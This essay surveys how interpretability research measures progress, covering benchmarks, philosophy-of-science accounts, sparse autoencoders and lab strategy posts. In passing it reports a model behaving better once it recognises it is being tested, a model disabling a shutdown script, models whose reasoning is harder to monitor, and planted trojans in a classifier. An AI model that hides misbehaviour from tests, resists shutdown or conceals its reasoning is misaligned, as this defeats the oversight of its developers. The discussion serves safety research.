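DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) defended the platform in a commentary called *Let's move forward*. They argued that a scientific model of vision has to make a prediction from any image, which most psychological theories cannot do, and that researchers need a common way to compare such models. Researchers can add controlled experiments to the benchmark. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) replied that neural networks are "a language for expressing computational hypotheses", so a failed experiment counts against one network, not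 the whole approach.

The proposal to add controlled experiments answers much of the objection, provided that nobody averages their results with the other scores. If a platform averages scores from 50 sets of ordinary pictures and one experiment on outlines, a network can rise in the ranking while failing the only test that distinguishes outline from texture. Someone who wants to know how vision works should look at that test separately.

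MIB, the public benchmark for finding circuits, has the weakness that Bowers and colleagues describe. Its main scores depend on a model's output, and Méloux and colleagues found very different circuits that matched the output about equally well. Karvonen and colleagues came closer to a psychologist's controlled experiment in the tests where they edited one part of a prompt and asked whether the behaviour would change.

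### What would count as progress

Philosophers of science disagree about what scientific progress is, and interpretability's record depends on whose account one uses.

| Account | What counts as progress | Example from interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems (Larry Laudan, *Progress and Its Problems*, 1977) | The field solves more of the problems it recognises | Steering methods that nearly match prompting |
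| Gaining knowledge (Alexander Bird, *What Is Scientific Progress?*, 2007) | The field establishes more truths | The finding that some popular saliency maps hardly depend on what a network learned |
| Gaining understanding (Finnur Dellsén, *Scientific Progress*, 2016) | People can correctly explain or predict more | Predicting which sums a small network will find hard |

Laudan's account fits benchmark fields best, because a benchmark is a problem with an agreed test for a solution. But it also implies, awkwardly, that while sparse autoencoder researchers regarded reconstruction error as their problem, every reduction in it counted as progress, even if they learned nothing about the model. Unlike a leaderboard, Laudan's account leaves room for criticising a field's choice of problems.

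Bird counts beliefs as progress only if they are true and well supported, so a lucky guess doesn't qualify. By his standard, negative results such as the saliency tests are among interpretability's most secure achievements. Dellsén thinks knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. His main example is Einstein's 1905 explanation of why tiny particles jiggle in water. It relied on atoms, whose existence some leading physicists still doubted, so it may not have been knowledge at the time. But it let physicists explain and predict the motion. Dellsén's account comes closest to treating progress as accumulated explanation, and it favours the work on modular addition.

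The idea that mature science is cumulative comes largely from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In what Kuhn called normal science, results accumulate because researchers share a *paradigm*, a set of admired achievements from which they learn which puzzles are worth solving and what a solution looks like. In a revolution, a new paradigm displaces an incompatible old one, and the field may lose some of its earlier solutions. Fields without a paradigm have rival schools that keep restarting from the foundations, as Kuhn thought writers on optics did before Newton.

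Kuhn also suggested that progress looks so obvious in normal science partly because no rival schools question its aims. That is a reason for caution when contrasting benchmark-driven fields with interpretability. A benchmark defines what counts as a solution, so research that uses one will seem cumulative whether or not the puzzle was worth solving. Interpretability researchers still argue about their basic units. Cammarata wants "rapid normal science" on networks' own neurons, but many of his critics don't accept that neurons are the right place to start, and Kuhn's normal science begins only after such arguments have ended.

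### From a score to a conclusion

Suppose interpretability researchers do adopt benchmarks. They then need to know what a good score entitles them to believe. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow an answer from psychological testing, where researchers have long had to justify the step from a test result to a claim about intelligence. They write the step as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ stands for the scores of a set of models, $I$ for the conclusion and $A$ for the assumptions that connect them. Bolder conclusions need more assumptions, and one false assumption can be enough to break the argument. They wrote these conditions for predictive models, but the conditions can also be applied to MIB's circuit-finding methods.

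| Conclusion about a high-scoring method | What has to be true | Does it hold for MIB? |
|---|---|---|
| It would do as well on new examples of the same task | The test examples are independent of the method, representative and numerous enough | Probably, thanks to the private test set |
| It would do as well on related tasks and by other measures | Results stay similar when the task or the measure changes | Partly, since one of the newer method's two advantages disappeared on new tasks |
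| It is better at finding mechanisms in general | The tasks and scores capture what finding a mechanism means | Doubtful, since very different circuits can reproduce the same output |
| It produces better explanations | A tested theory links the quality of an explanation to the score | No, because nobody has such a theory |

ImageNet researchers had good evidence for a modest claim about which classifiers are better, and they could stop there. Interpretability researchers usually want to draw the conclusion in the last row.

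Low scores also need careful interpretation. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in which 160 teams used a long-running survey of more than 4,200 American families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores would show that life outcomes are unpredictable only if the teams had tried a wide enough range of methods and had enough data, with everything relevant measured. The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, but still missed important facts. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the families learned that one child with surprisingly good grades had strong support from people outside the immediate family.

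The same caution applies to MIB's chance-level scores for the carried digit in Gemma. Unless the methods could have found a carried digit, these scores don't show that Gemma adds without carrying.

Even when a score is valid, basing decisions on it requires further assumptions. A company that releases a model because an auditing tool found nothing is assuming that its release rule accounts for how much harm a missed fault could do, and that the rule has no harmful side effects, such as encouraging developers to train models to pass the audit.

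### The case for benchmarks and the risk of narrowing

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) argue for benchmarks in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks. They call the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive" and want researchers to build tools that engineers can use to diagnose and repair networks, with benchmarks to show whether the tools work.

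Some of the same researchers followed their own advice in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 *trojans* in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch, that makes the network give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The 16 saliency methods they tried often failed to highlight the trigger, even in pictures that contained it. The researchers knew where the trigger was, so they could check the saliency maps against it instead of judging whether the maps looked sensible.

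The most serious objection to this programme is that benchmarks narrow what a field explores over time. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) write that until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged one another's work much as other scientists do, by peer review and theoretical argument. By their account, benchmarks then replaced much of this with comparisons of predictive accuracy. Newcomers could contribute quickly and funders could see progress, but researchers had less and less reason to explore anything that would not raise a score soon.

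*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, reports that Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks for the decline of methods such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines after deep learning took off around 2014. Deep networks could reliably improve their benchmark scores by growing larger. When only a record score leads to a prestigious publication, Koch and Peterson write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

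We can't tell from this history how much of the narrowing was a mistake. Older methods may have faded because they worked less well, which is what a benchmark is supposed to reveal. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite research suggesting that using several competing benchmarks is not a simple solution, because researchers can then report the ones on which their method does best.

Interpretability has also narrowed without much help from benchmarks. Sparse autoencoders absorbed a large share of researchers' effort in 2024, before the field had a common test of their usefulness. A benchmark that admits any method can reduce a field's focus on one approach as well as increase it. AxBench later made interpretability somewhat more open by showing that prompting and a simple difference of averages did better at steering than sparse autoencoders.

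Koch and Peterson's warning matters more when a field is choosing a permanent target. If interpretability researchers had agreed in 2022 to compete on finding trojans in image classifiers, they might have become very good at a task that helps little with today's language models. Räuker and colleagues' argument is stronger for benchmarks that represent a job someone needs done, such as finding a planted fault, than for a single score meant to represent interpretability as a whole.

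### Circuits as a natural science

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues took natural science as their model in *Zoom In* (2020), the essay that launched much of today's work on circuits. They compared looking at individual neurons and connections to the first use of microscopes in biology. Early microscopists described cells before anyone could score the descriptions, and their work was valuable because others could look at the same things and disagree.

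*Zoom In* claims that networks contain meaningful features, that weighted connections join these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It presents these claims as speculative and compares them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survived, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

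The essay responds to the lack of an agreed metric by arguing that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong. If a neuron supposedly detects curves bending in one direction, researchers can generate the image that activates it most, draw artificial curves and rotate them until the neuron stops responding, and read from its weights how it combines simpler line detectors. They can also write weights by hand, following their explanation, and check whether the result behaves like the original neuron. If the explanation is wrong, some of these tests should fail.

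A claim can be falsifiable for years without anyone trying to falsify it. *Zoom In* described a car detector that Cammarata, one of its co-authors, now thinks he misread, and nobody published a refutation for six years. A leaderboard would at least have given someone a reason to check.

The groups that studied modular addition and permutations did better without a benchmark. Stander and colleagues challenged the matrix account within ten months, using the same task and network design. Those networks were small and easy to retrain, and rival explanations led to different predictions about them. A field modeled on natural science therefore seems to need falsifiable claims and also researchers who can easily repeat the work and get credit for doing so.

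Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. Reproducible claims hold across repeated runs and small changes, and predictive claims let researchers anticipate failures that nobody has yet observed.

Their example is a network that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine form of "doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes this. It might respond to doctors, in which case the network is inferring gender from the job, or it might respond to men, in which case the network is doing what it should. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, both readings fit every example, and repeating the test won't distinguish them. Their predictions differ only for new cases, such as a female doctor or a male nurse. This is the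 same problem as with the neuron for round outlines, and it is why Lee and colleagues say that falsifiability and reproducibility are necessary but not sufficient for acting on an explanation.

They then judge four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
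| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as signs of damage on an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. Attention maps show how much information a transformer takes from each part of its input. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because their features depend on the training data. In one case, researchers found a feature in chat data for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

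None of the four meets all three criteria, but the verdicts are hard to check because five of the twelve are "maybe" and Lee and colleagues don't set a threshold for passing. A trivial claim can also satisfy every criterion. "If you delete the last layer, the model will answer badly" is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but it explains almost nothing.

To exclude such claims, researchers would have to test whether an explanation predicts more than a simpler rival does on the same cases. That comparison would be most of a benchmark, but it would evaluate predictions derived from explanations and would not require every group to pursue the same score. Wu and colleagues' accuracy guarantees for permutation networks are a working example.

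### Measured usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and came to regret how it had measured progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains the team's change of strategy. The team had found designs that lowered reconstruction error, but could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant or how low it needed to be. It learned far more from predicting that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar data and finding that they did not.

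The team now recommends that researchers start with a "North Star", a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, and choose a *proxy task* that they can test on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would change the researcher's mind about progress towards the goal. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, whether or not these involve looking inside the model.

Its main example comes from Anthropic. The rate of misbehaviour in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. This simple steering method made an important safety test useful again, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

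The example also shows how a direction can be useful even when researchers can't explain its effects. The direction might have been mixed up with concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened but says that researchers should check for it. They can only do so by explaining what the direction represents.

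Proxy tasks can fail like other proxy metrics. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only a model that openly thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector would score very well on a test made of these cases but miss real deception. The paper therefore tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxy tasks and not to treat them as benchmarks to maximise. It also accepts a broad range of tasks, including testing what an explanation predicts about a new intervention, which is close to what *Zoom In* and Lee and colleagues ask for.

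One commenter on the post objected that people can rarely say in advance how an important discovery will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin choosing only projects that would be useful within ten years. The team thinks this "might be true" and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, but believes too many in the field already do. It suggests setting a time limit on exploration and aiming to find early signs that an idea works within two weeks. That seems very short for work like correcting the accounts of modular addition, which took years.

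Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's main long-term aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within six to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of detail.

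The reasons Lindsey puts first are about need more than failure. Anthropic has to investigate why its models misbehaved in particular incidents, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time. The company also expects to learn less from what models write down. Its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

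Judging methods by their present usefulness means comparing them with whatever alternatives work that year, which can undervalue research on future problems. In 2025 the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, so the team didn't need to look inside the model. If models write down less of their reasoning, the same investigation might require tools that would have seemed like wasted effort in 2025.

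### Gao's defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, based his reply to the pragmatic turn on a similar point. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. He compares less ambitious approaches to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can expose several false assumptions at once.

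Gao wants this research to be measured. He says it has good measures and is nowhere near exhausting them. He proposes faithfulness tests for circuits and, for features, the kind of simulation test that Tigges and colleagues later used on neurons.

Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao would measure progress by how strict a test the best explanations can pass. Unlike a fixed benchmark, the test would get harder as the field improves. This could discourage researchers from adopting stricter tests, since their results may look no more impressive than before. Lin saw the same problem with strong baselines in document retrieval. Gao's solution is for the field to value rigour more highly, but that would be hard to bring about.

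As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for simple behaviours. A well-known circuit from 2022, for completing a sentence with the right name, had more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left out the model's other main kind of layer. His group's recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly stricter test. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his group trained new models to have sparse connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. He expects researchers can extend the technique to existing models, but that remains to be shown.

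A commenter questioned whether full understanding is possible, because a large model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question isn't enough, because some structure elsewhere in the model might still change the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but was discouraged by components that counteract the rest of a circuit or take over when another part is disabled. Gao also says that full understanding might not be possible, but defends pursuing it because success would be very valuable.

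Gao and the DeepMind team disagree less about testing than their titles suggest. Both want tests that an explanation can fail, and both expect to replace a test once its flaws become clear. They disagree more deeply about what networks are like. The DeepMind team suspects that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect its performance. It is willing to leave the tail unexplained. Partial explanations could be good enough for safety work if dangerous behaviour depends mostly on the clear structure. But if it often depends on the tail, those explanations will fail in the unusual situations where people most need them, and Gao's stricter tests could reveal those failures.
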